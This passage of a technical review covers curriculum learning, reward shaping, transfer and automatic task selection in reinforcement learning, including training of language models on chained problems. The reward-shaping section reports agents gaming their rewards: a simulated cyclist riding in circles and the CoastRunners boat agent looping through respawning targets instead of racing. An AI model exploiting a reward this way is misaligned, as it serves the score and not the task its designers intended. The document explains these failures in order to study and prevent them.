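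The program produced about 5,000 variants of 10 training integrals. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, solved 1 percent of 100 test integrals before training on the variants and 82 percent afterwards. When trained the same way on only the 10 original integrals, it never solved more than 3 percent, and its score fell to 0 within 30 steps. Simonds and Yoshiyama credit the gradual steps in difficulty among the variants. But the variants also gave the model about 500 times as many problems, and they did not try training it on 5,000 integrals as hard as the originals, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from easier problems or from more of them. LADDER also has no rule for presenting the easy variants first.

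A larger model, with seven billion parameters, started from a higher score. Training on 9,000 variants of old exam questions raised it from 50 to 73 percent on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. A further step raised the score to 90 percent. For each question the model still got wrong, the program generated about 800 variants of it and trained the model on them, counting the question as solved if a correct answer appeared at any point. The 73 percent is the fairer measure, because the further step let the model check every attempt against an answer-checker, which students taking the exam can't do.

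The model did not reliably produce easier variants. A symbolic solver given five seconds failed on about 8 percent of the variants for the small model, and many more were harder than the problems they came from. The paper's own example has this fault. It starts from (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1), and offers x²/(x⁴ + 1) as an easier version and 1/(x² + 1) as an even easier one. The first expression simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), so the third is the original problem again, and the second is much harder.

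*LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to turn a robot instruction such as "put the mug in the microwave and close it" into a list of subtasks in a formal planning language. For each subtask, the model also names the settings to vary, such as how far a drawer must open, and orders some examples from easy to hard. An existing curriculum algorithm then takes over. The robot gets a reward of 1 for completing a subtask and nothing for partial progress.

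They compared this with subtasks alone, with detailed rewards for progress that they wrote and tuned by hand, and with a curriculum designed entirely by people. Each figure is the average success rate of five trained policies, in percent:

| Task | Subtasks only | Hand-written progress rewards | LEACL | Human curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 0.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Put a bowl on a plate | 11.8 | 71.0 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
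| Put ketchup in a basket | 0.0 | 29.8 | 89.4 | 86.3 |
| Turn on a stove, put a pot on it | 8.2 | 21.1 | 60.6 | 79.7 |
| Put a mug in a microwave, close it | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.9 | 89.0 |

A policy trained on the whole task, with a reward only at the end, scored 0 on all five tasks. Splitting the task into subtasks was barely better. (The paper's text gives 32.8 percent for the bowl task and its results table gives 11.8, but the conclusion is the same with either figure.) A subtask such as grasping a drawer handle is short, but random movement still almost never completes it, so the robot also needed easier versions of each step. Human designers did better than the language model on three of the five tasks, though they revised their curricula several times and the model produced its own in one attempt. People had also supplied the full vocabulary of conditions from which the model built the subtasks.

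### Reward for partial progress

A designer can also leave the task whole and give the agent extra reward for getting closer to the goal. This is *reward shaping*, and it can go wrong because the agent maximises the total reward, including the extra reward.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated agent to balance on a bicycle and ride to a goal. In early experiments, they rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it collected reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

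In 2016, OpenAI described a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean racing well. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

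Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules out the bicycle's mistake. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. For a move from s to s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Take γ = 1 and a loop through three states, from A to B to C and back to A. The extra rewards add up to

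[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Around a loop of any length, every potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total shaping reward is zero. If the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal in metres, riding 10 metres closer adds 10 to the reward and riding 10 metres away subtracts 10.

When γ is below 1, a loop can earn extra reward, but the agent still has no reason to prefer it. Over T steps from state s₀ to state s_T, the discounted extra rewards sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). As T grows, the first term shrinks to zero (provided the potentials are bounded), leaving −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Adding the same amount to every policy's return cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Such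 a reward may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show that from what is known about the task.

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy for the original reward, even when that reward is faulty. In CoastRunners, the original reward was the points for hitting targets, so shaping would have left circling the lagoon as attractive as before. The fix would be to reward finishing the race and treat the targets as hints about progress.

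With γ = 1, the shaping rewards over a whole attempt add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If attempts can end in states with different potentials, the agent has a reason to prefer some endings over others, for example to crash close to the goal. Setting the potential to zero at every ending removes this incentive.

The guarantee also doesn't mean that the agent will find the best policy, or find it sooner. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several common learning methods, this kind of shaping produces the same updates as starting the agent with the potentials as its first estimates of how good each state is. Shaping therefore saves time when those estimates are good, but the agent has to unlearn them when they are bad.

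Distance from the goal is often a bad estimate of progress. When Florensa and colleagues added a penalty for this distance to their two robot tasks, it made little difference with the ring and considerably worsened learning with the key. They also describe how a reward for closeness can teach an arm to put the ring down beside the peg, because lifting the ring over the top would first move it away from its target. Heravi and colleagues found that hand-written progress rewards produced "sloppy" movements that kept making progress without ever meeting all the conditions for success.

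Potential-based shaping can also fail to help a language model trained with GRPO when all its answers to a problem are wrong. Suppose each answer's score is its total reward, γ is 1 and the potential is zero at the end. All the answers to one problem start from the same state, so shaping adds the same amount to every score, and GRPO subtracts it again with the group average. Eight wrong answers still tie, and the model learns nothing from them. To break the tie, a designer has to give partial credit that the guarantee does not cover, or start the model from somewhere it can sometimes succeed, as POPE does.

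## Carrying skill from easier tasks to harder ones

Easier starts and subtasks save time only if what the agent learns from them helps on the next task. This transfer was automatic in the corridor. But a robot that moves from flat ground to stairs has to keep some habits and change others, so the designer has to decide what it carries over.

### What an agent can take along

The simplest thing to carry over is the network's weights, so that training on the new task starts from the policy learned on the old one. An agent that estimates how good each state or action is can also keep those estimates. As with reward shaping, they speed up learning if they roughly fit the new task and slow it down otherwise.

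An agent can also reuse stored experience, because some learning methods can train on attempts by a different policy. If the tasks differ only in their rewards, a program can recalculate the rewards in old attempts for the new task. For example, when a robot misses its goal, it can still learn from that attempt how to reach the place where it ended up.

Finally, the old policy can control the first steps of an attempt at the new task. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum*, using a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with a series of goals along a hand-drawn path. In a tenth of the attempts, the policy for the previous goal controlled the robot for a random number of steps, then a second policy took over and tried to reach the new goal. The main policy learned from these attempts as well as its own. In one setup,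 after 3 million steps, the robot had mastered goals up to 92 percent of the way along the path with this method, compared with 82 percent without it.

### Successor features

When only the rewards change, an agent can sometimes do well on a new task before practising it at all. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features, φ · w. The features φ describe what happened, such as how much food and water the agent found, and the weights w give the value of each in the current task. The *successor features* ψ(s, a) of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows that policy afterwards. The expected return is then

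Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Learning ψ takes practice, but a new task changes only w, so the agent can re-evaluate every old policy by multiplication. Suppose it stands at a fork and has two old policies, one learned for finding food and one for finding water:

| Old policy | Successor features of going left | Successor features of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Food-seeking | 4 food, 1 water | 2 food, 1 water |
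| Water-seeking | 0 food, 2 water | 1 food, 5 water |

In a new task, food is worth 1 and water 2. The food-seeking policy would earn 6 by going left and 4 by going right, and the water-seeking policy would earn 4 by going left and 11 by going right. The highest return is 11, so the agent goes right. If water were worth only 0.5, the four returns, in the same order, would be 4.5, 2.5, 1 and 3.5, so the agent would go left.

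The agent repeats this comparison in every state, so it can follow one policy in one room and the other in the next. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good on the new task as each of the old policies, provided the estimates of Q are exact. If the estimates are wrong by up to ε, its return falls short of the best old policy's by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and errors of up to 0.1, the maximum shortfall is 2.

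The guarantee is relative to the agent's old policies, not the best possible one. If the new reward lies in a room that no old policy visits, the successor features contain nothing that leads there. The environment also has to work the same way in every task, because moving a wall makes the stored totals wrong. The method therefore suits a curriculum that changes the goals better than one that changes the terrain. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extends the guarantees to tasks whose rewards are not exact weighted sums of the features.

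### Measuring transfer

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe several ways to compare an agent that has practised on other tasks with one that has not. Here are two invented learning curves, showing success rates on a target task:

| Attempts at the target | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 85% |
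| After easier tasks | 20% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The *jumpstart* is the difference in success rate before any training on the target task, here 20 percentage points. The difference in final level is −5 points, because the agent that started from scratch ends higher. *Time to threshold* is how long an agent takes to reach a chosen level. If success rates change steadily between the columns, the prepared agent reaches 60 percent after 15,000 attempts and the agent that started from scratch after 30,000. Over all 50,000 attempts, the prepared agent succeeds about 33,000 times, 48 percent more than the other agent's total of about 22,250.

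None of these figures includes the practice on easier tasks. Suppose that practice took 12,000 attempts, each taking as much compute as an attempt at the target task. The prepared agent then needs 27,000 attempts in all to reach 60 percent, still fewer than the 30,000 needed by the agent that started from scratch. But it needs 42,000 to reach 80 percent, more than the other agent's 40,000. Whether the curriculum helped therefore depends on the threshold and on whether the designer counts the earlier practice.

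Taylor and Stone recommend counting training time on all the tasks when the earlier tasks were built to teach a harder one, as in most curricula. Counting only time on the target task makes sense when the earlier practice was already done for another reason, or when the time it took can be spread over many targets. Taylor and Stone found that most transfer work at that point assumed a human had chosen the earlier tasks, yet did not count the time spent on them.

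### When earlier practice does harm

*Negative transfer* occurs when training on one task worsens performance on another. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small language model, on single school maths problems from the GSM8K collection. Its accuracy on propositional logic puzzles fell from 22.9 to 12.4 percent. Training it instead on chains of the same kind of problem raised accuracy to 47.1 percent, so whether the training helped or hurt did not depend only on the subject of the problems. These scores measure accuracy before any practice on logic, and the weakened model might have caught up with some.

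*Forgetting* is the loss of skills on earlier tasks while the agent trains on later ones. The simulated runner described earlier, whose commanded speed rose on a fixed schedule, became much worse at speeds it had already mastered. The usual remedy is to keep some old tasks in the training mixture. The reverse curriculum for robot arms, for example, drew a third of its starting positions from earlier rounds. Forgetting is less of a risk when the new tasks contain the old ones. Motwani and colleagues trained their model on single problems, then on chains of two, three, four and five, without returning to the shorter ones. Its accuracy on single problems stayed between 85 and 86 percent throughout the later stages, though its accuracy on chains of three fell from 40.1 to 36.4 percent in the last stage.

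An agent can also lose some of its ability to learn. One cause is that it stops trying alternatives. If an easy stage has taught an agent to turn left at a junction 99.9 percent of the time, and the next stage rewards turning right, the agent will at first turn right only once in 1,000 attempts. That is about as rarely as an untrained agent crosses the ten-step corridor. A network's weights can also become harder to change after long training, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

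Motwani and colleagues suspect that a loss of variety limited their model's training on single problems. When they gave that training as much computing power as their whole curriculum, accuracy on chains of two was 37.1 percent, no better than the 39.4 percent from a shorter run. But the model may still have been able to learn, and more practice on single problems may just not have helped with chains. One remedy for lost variety is a bonus for varied behaviour, though such a bonus did not help POPE's model with its hard problems. Another is to restart part of the learner, as Li, Zhai and colleagues did. Whenever the goal changed, they reset their second policy and discarded its stored attempts, while the main policy kept what it had learned.

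### What theory proves about the size of the steps

A curriculum saves practice if all its stages together take fewer attempts than learning the target directly. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes when the saving is exponential. Suppose that learning the target directly takes C^L attempts, and that a designer can divide the learning into L stages, each taking about C attempts for an agent that has mastered the stage before. The curriculum then takes about L × C attempts. With C = 2 and L = 10, this gives 20 attempts instead of 1,024, as in the corridor.

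A stage that requires p new choices at once takes C^p tries, so the largest stage soon accounts for most of the total. Going straight from the first step of the corridor to all ten takes 2 + 2^9 = 514 tries, about half as many as with no curriculum. Two stages of five steps take 32 tries each, or 64 in total.

Bu and colleagues prove that training in stages exponentially reduces the training needed for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They assume that each stage's solution is the beginning of the next stage's solution, and that the untrained model gives all permitted next steps similar probabilities. Without the second assumption, a stage that adds only one step can require nearly as much training as the whole target if the untrained model almost never tries that step.

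Li, Zhai and colleagues study tasks that differ in their rewards, such as a series of goals in a grid. They build on an older guarantee for agents that improve their policy in small steps from sampled attempts. From a nearly optimal policy, the number of updates in the guarantee grows as a modest power of S, the number of states. From an arbitrary policy, it grows as S^(2S³), which for ten states is 10^2000. Their proof uses the curriculum to keep the agent nearly optimal at the start of every task:

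1. If the settings of two successive tasks differ by Δ, the best policy for the old task falls short of the best return on the new one by at most 2LΔ/(1 − γ)², where L limits how fast rewards can change with the settings.
2. The fast guarantee applies only if this shortfall is below a limit that shrinks like 1/S². Successive tasks must therefore lie within about 1/S² of each other.
3. The agent then starts every task in the fast region, and a curriculum of K tasks takes on the order of K × S updates.

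The first task also needs a nearly optimal policy, which is easy to find if the goal is where the agent starts. The environment's rules must be the same in all tasks. If the steps between tasks are larger, the old policy may start outside the fast region, where only the slow guarantee applies. The agent might still learn quickly, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

The proof compares two guarantees, so it does not show that direct training has to be slow. The corridor has about ten states, and random play crosses it once in 1,024 tries, far fewer than 10^2000. The proof also requires much smaller steps than designers use in practice. In a 12-by-12 grid, 1/S² is about 1/20,000, yet Li, Zhai and colleagues got good results there with a series of only 17 goals.

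Their maze experiment supports the claim that step size matters. Without the guide, doubling the distance between goals cut the robot's progress from 82 to 38 percent of the path. When rewards for old attempts were recalculated, the same change cut it only from 76 to 72 percent. The size of step an agent can manage therefore depends on how it learns as well as on the tasks.

A designer may not need to put the tasks in order. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse a small transformer trained on a mixture of problems that require anywhere from a few to many operations in sequence. The model first earns reward on short problems. Progress on these makes slightly longer ones solvable, and they then provide reward in turn. If each length in the mixture is at most a fixed multiple of the one before, the model progresses smoothly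 to longer problems. If the gaps are larger, it earns almost no reward on the longer problems for a long time and then improves suddenly. In an experiment on multiplication, a mixture with gaps between the numbers of digits also caused long plateaus.

The proof assumes that the model already performs every operation perfectly and only has to learn how to combine them. Without that assumption, an error on a long problem could come from a failed operation or a wrong combination.

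### Training a model to combine what it knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a language model can learn to combine skills it already has. They gave 25 simple operations on strings of letters made-up names such as func_16, so that the model could not guess what a function did from its name. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string. Applied in that order, they turn "tihess" into "tihes" and then "sehit".

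The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first learned each function by imitating its own correct solutions, with the definitions removed. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding only the right final string. They trained on one set of functions and tested on combinations of the others, so the model could not succeed by memorising particular pairs.

After training on single functions, the model solved about 90 percent of single-function problems, but fewer than 25 percent of problems with two functions and almost none with three or more. After training on two-function problems, it solved 64 percent of those, about 30 percent of problems with three functions and 15 percent of those with four. Training on an equal mixture of one- and two-function problems also generalised well to longer problems. When the model was instead trained to imitate correct solutions to the same two-function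 problems, it solved only 15 percent of problems with two functions and at most 2.6 percent of those with three.

Training on pairs of functions also changed the kind of errors the model made. After training on single functions, its most common mistake on three-function problems was to ignore the combination, for example by applying only one function. After training on pairs, it never did this, and most of its errors came from misapplying an individual function.

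Motwani and colleagues did something similar with ordinary word problems, chaining GSM8K problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next. In one chain, the $10 a babysitter earns is used to set the price of a wallet at $100, and the $5 still needed to buy the wallet becomes the number of pages in a letter. Only the last answer earned a reward. If errors on each problem were independent, a model that solved 82.8 percent of single problems would solve 68.5 percent of chains of two. Before this training, the model solved only 35.1 percent, so using an earlier answer in a later problem is evidently a separate skill.

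Their curriculum trained for 200 steps at each length from one to five. The table compares it with three other ways of spending the same computing power, and gives accuracy in percent on new chains:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
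| All lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Increasing length | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

The curriculum clearly beat training on single problems or on the longest chains alone. It also raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME maths competition from 5.1 to 10.5 percent, while ordinary training on single problems reached 6.9 percent.

The comparison with the mixture is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues' theory suggests that a mixture of lengths one to five should work, because no length is more than twice the one before. But after training on the mixture, the model was far worse at chains of two than before, even though these made up a fifth of its practice. A drop that large looks more like training that went wrong than the normal effect of mixing lengths. The result is therefore weak evidence that the order mattered, especially since an equal mixture worked for Yuan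 and colleagues.

### What the practice tasks have to contain

In these experiments, practising skills separately did not teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same for maths. Reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69 percent, but the models still mostly failed on problems that required combining two of them.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one group of models on single operations on stored data, such as inserting a number into a list, and another group on sequences of operations. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on both.

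They explain this with a bound. If a model makes errors on a share e of single-operation problems, its failure rate over a sequence of T operations is at most C × e. C is at least T, and it grows if the practice problems rarely include the situations that come up midway through a sequence. With an error rate of 1 percent and ten operations, the bound is 10 percent if practice covers those situations perfectly. If practice leaves some of them out entirely, there is no bound. Conversely, a model that completes a sequence must have got the first operation right, so success on sequences implies success on single operations with similar inputs.

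The model also needs the individual skills that the new task requires. Yuan and colleagues tested their string-trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One model had learned the basics of Countdown but had never practised it with reinforcement learning. Training on combinations of string functions raised its accuracy on three-number problems from about 17 to 35 percent. A model that had the same string training but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

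It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if the model has never seen an example. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models practised chains of three to five algebra problems, but they improved only if their earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Models that knew only the separate skills gained nothing. The paper notes that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions without any such examples. The length of the practice problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which a model can sometimes get right by luck or partial understanding, whereas a model that starts with chains of three to five may almost never earn a reward.

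A model that learns to solve pairs of linked problems often gets better at longer chains too. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked maths problems instead of the original single problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58 to 78 percent for a 30-billion-parameter model.

The difficulty of a combination also depends on its structure, not only its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and arrangements of the calculation they had never seen. The models learned calculations that split into two similar halves before long one-sided ones, and some one-sided arrangements remained unreliable even when they needed no more levels of calculation. Likewise, the models that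 He and colleagues trained on combined tasks lost accuracy fastest when they had to work out several branches separately and then merge the results. A curriculum that increases only the number of steps can therefore miss what makes the target hard, as straight-line distance did in the maze.

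## Scoring tasks by what the agent can learn from them

The people who built the curricula for string functions and word problems knew which tasks were easier. Nobody knows this for thousands of random mazes, and the most useful mazes change as the agent improves. An automatic teacher therefore scores each task by its estimate of how much the agent would gain from practising it, usually based on the agent's recent attempts. It then picks high-scoring tasks more often.

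### Three scores and five tasks

*Learning progress* is how fast performance on a task has recently changed. *Learnability* is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is zero for tasks the agent always or never solves and highest, at 0.25, for tasks it solves half the time. *Regret* is the gap between the best possible return on a task and the agent's return.

This example compares the three scores on five invented tasks, where success earns 1 and failure earns 0. A perfect agent would always succeed at A, C and E.

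| Task | Pass rate | Learning progress | Learnability | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the agent always succeeds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: a coin toss that no skill can improve | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C: the pass rate rose from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| D: impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: solvable, but the agent has never solved it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) interpret learnability as an expected improvement. The agent gets a success to learn from with probability p, and its success rate can rise by at most 1 − p. But the factor 1 − p assumes that a perfect agent would always succeed. This is false for the coin toss, so B keeps the top learnability score forever. In *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) object to difficulty-based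 teachers because the agent may have stopped improving on a task of medium difficulty.

Learning progress correctly gives B a low score, but it gives E the same score as the impossible task D until the agent first succeeds at E. In *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020), an agent with a learning-progress teacher never earned a positive return on any task in a series of mazes with obstacles.

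Regret separates D from E, but it gives E the highest score, even though an agent that always fails at E learns nothing there. Early in training, most tasks are like E. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) therefore begins with random paths from easier to harder levels and uses an estimate of regret only after the agent has covered many of them. To compute regret, the teacher also needs the best possible return on each task, which it usually doesn't have.

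None of the three scores measures how the agent earned its reward, so a task can also score well because the agent is learning to exploit a flaw in it.

### Bandit teachers

A teacher that always picked the task with the highest score would never detect that another task had become learnable. Researchers call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, by analogy with a gambler who must divide plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. For a teacher, each task is a machine and the payout is learning progress, which changes as the agent learns.

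Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, describe several bandit teachers. The simplest repeats these steps:

1. The teacher usually picks the task with the largest estimated progress, whether up or down, and occasionally picks one at random.
2. The agent trains on that task and gets a score.
3. The payout r is this score minus the agent's previous score on the same task.
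4. The teacher changes its estimate Q for the task to αr + (1 − α)Q, where α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose α is 0.5 and every estimate starts at zero. When C's pass rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3, its estimate becomes 0.1. If the next score is 0.3 again, the estimate halves to 0.05. If the teacher then picks A at random and finds that its pass rate has fallen from 1 to 0.8, A's estimate becomes −0.1. This is larger than C's in absolute value, so the teacher returns to A before the agent forgets more. Using the absolute value improved almost all of the teachers that Matiisen and colleagues tried.

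The researchers tested one teacher in Minecraft on a series of mazes that ended with four rooms separated by walls and lava. An agent that trained only on the hardest maze made no progress, and one that sampled the mazes uniformly learned slowly. The bandit teacher did about as well as a curriculum they had tuned by hand. They also trained a network to add nine-digit numbers. The bandit teachers beat uniform sampling and the best known hand-made curriculum when one setting limited the length of both numbers. When the two lengths varied separately, uniform sampling was competitive.

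In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017), Graves, Bellemare and colleagues measured progress by how much a training update reduced the network's prediction error. Measuring this on the example the network has just trained on takes little compute but overestimates progress, because the error on that example tends to fall even if it rises on others. Using a second example from the same task corrects this. Measuring progress on the target task would be more direct, but it is noisy and shows little while the target is still too hard.

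They also divided progress by processing time. If one task yields twice the progress of another but takes four times as long, the teacher should prefer the shorter task. In experiments on prediction tasks rather than reinforcement learning, their method in some cases halved the time the network needed to reach a satisfactory level. They chose a bandit algorithm whose guarantees hold however the rewards change. Matiisen and colleagues found that algorithms of this kind did poorly in their own tests, which they attributed to the algorithms not assuming that progress changes smoothly.

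Keeping a separate estimate for each task is impractical when the settings are continuous, because the agent almost never meets the same setting twice. ALP-GMM, the method of Portelas and colleagues, compares each new return with the return at the nearest setting already tried, and takes the absolute difference as progress. It fits two to ten bell curves to the latest 250 settings and their progress, then draws most new tasks from the curves with high average progress and 20 percent at random from the whole range.

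In one test, a simulated walker with short legs had to cross obstacle courses, most of which were impossible for it. With ALP-GMM it mastered 14.9 percent of the test courses, compared with 8.6 percent for an older learning-progress method. Both methods did significantly better than random sampling. With a hand-made curriculum that started with the easiest courses, the walker mastered over 20 percent, so learning progress only partly made up for not knowing which courses were easy.

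### Prioritized Level Replay

Many games generate their levels from a number, called a seed. A teacher may have no control over what a new seed produces, but it can load an old level again. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, use this to build a curriculum:

1. At the start of each attempt, the program either loads an unseen level or replays an old one. Replays become more common as the agent sees more of the training levels.
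2. For a replay, the program draws a level with probability (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C. P_S favours levels with high scores, and P_C favours those the agent has not played for a long time.
3. The agent plays the level and trains on the attempt.
4. The program records a new score for the level and the time of the attempt.

Jiang and colleagues score a level using a *value network*, which many agents train alongside the policy to predict the return from the current situation. The score is the average size of the network's errors during the latest attempt. They expect errors to be small on levels the agent always solves or always fails, because both outcomes are predictable, and larger on levels it is just learning to solve.

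P_S weights levels by the rank of their scores, giving the level ranked r a weight of (1/r)^(1/β). In the main experiments β was 0.1, so the second-ranked level had (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024, of the weight of the first. With ρ also at 0.1, the top level got about 90 percent of the replays until its score fell. Nearly all the other levels could get a new score only through P_C, which may explain why the method beat uniform sampling only when it used both P_S and P_C.

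Jiang and colleagues tested the method on the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark, with 200 training levels per game. On new levels, agents trained with it earned an average return that was 128 percent of that from uniform sampling. A version of Matiisen and colleagues' learning-progress teacher reached only 103 percent. In a separate set of mazes, the replayed levels became steadily harder during training, although the method received no information about difficulty.

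### What the stand-ins for regret measure

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that the original method gives no guarantee about the levels where the agent does worst, and shows how to obtain one by choosing levels based on their regret. Regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown, so later versions replaced it with one of two quantities that a program can calculate.

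*Maximum Monte Carlo* takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level, subtracts the value network's prediction at each step and averages the differences. *Positive value loss* measures how much better an attempt went than the network predicted:

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k, 0)

δ_k = r_k + γV(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k)

T is the length of the attempt, r_k the reward at step k and V(s_k) the predicted return from the state at that step. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later steps. If λ and γ are both 1, the inner sum is the actual remaining return minus the predicted return. Steps where the result was worse than predicted count as zero.

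If the value network predicts the correct pass rate throughout each attempt, Maximum Monte Carlo gives tasks A to E scores of 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0 and 0. It overrates the coin toss, and it misses E because the highest return on E is still zero. On task C, the return exceeds the prediction by 0.7 in the 30 percent of attempts that succeed, and failures count as zero, so the positive value loss is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The same calculation gives p(1 − p) for any task with pass rate p, so under these assumptions positive value loss equals learnability, not regret.

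A poor value network makes both scores worse. Suppose the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, and the network predicts 0.8 on every level because its inputs don't distinguish them. A level the agent always solves has a positive value loss of 0.2, while a level it solves half the time has 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The score increases with the pass rate, so the teacher prioritizes levels the agent has already mastered.

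Rutherford and colleagues found much the same in practice. They trained a simulated robot with limited-range distance sensors to reach a goal on maps with many obstacles. They then reran the trained policy on 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many solved levels also scored highly. Rutherford and colleagues suspect poor value predictions are the cause.

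They also looked at which levels each method had stored for replay during training. ACCEL, in the table below, is a version of Prioritized Level Replay that also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels.

| Levels | Average learnability | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 69% |
| Prioritized Level Replay, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| Prioritized Level Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 84% |
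| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 97% |
| Direct selection by learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

On this measure, the levels chosen for replay were hardly better than random ones. The last row shows Rutherford and colleagues' own method, Sampling for Learnability. In this environment, it tests the current policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 100 with the highest p(1 − p), trains on those for 50 updates and then starts again with new levels.

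The final test used 10,000 random solvable levels and compared each agent's success rate on the levels where it did worst. All the methods had similar averages over the full set, but the agent trained on levels chosen for learnability did better on its worst levels than the others did on theirs. The result also held in a maze environment.

Regret worked well as a score when it was estimated closely. After removing all impossible levels, the researchers could use 1 − p as a close substitute for true regret, and it worked as well as learnability. With impossible levels included, 1 − p did poorly because it gives them the maximum score of 1. Choosing uniformly among levels with a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1 also beat the older methods, though by less than p(1 − p) did. A large part of the gain therefore came from excluding levels that were already solved or looked impossible.

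### Adding prediction errors and transfer

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, tried to improve the estimate of regret instead of replacing it. They argue that positive value loss misses the regret that arises when an agent misjudges where its actions will lead. They train another network to predict the next state and add its average error to the positive value loss. But in a task like the coin toss, this error stays high no matter how much the agent learns, because the outcome is random.

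TRACED also favours tasks that seem to help with others. Its *co-learnability* score for a task is the average fall in estimated regret on the tasks the agent replays next. All tasks practised in the same round receive the same credit, so the score cannot separate their effects within that round.

After 10,000 training updates, TRACED succeeded in 66 percent of attempts at 12 unfamiliar mazes, compared with 54 percent for ACCEL. A version of Prioritized Level Replay reached 65 percent, but took 20,000 updates. Cho and colleagues report no TRACED results at 20,000 updates because performance fluctuated later in training, so it is unclear whether the lead would last. On obstacle courses for a two-legged walker, TRACED averaged a return of 90 and ACCEL 50, out of a maximum of 300.

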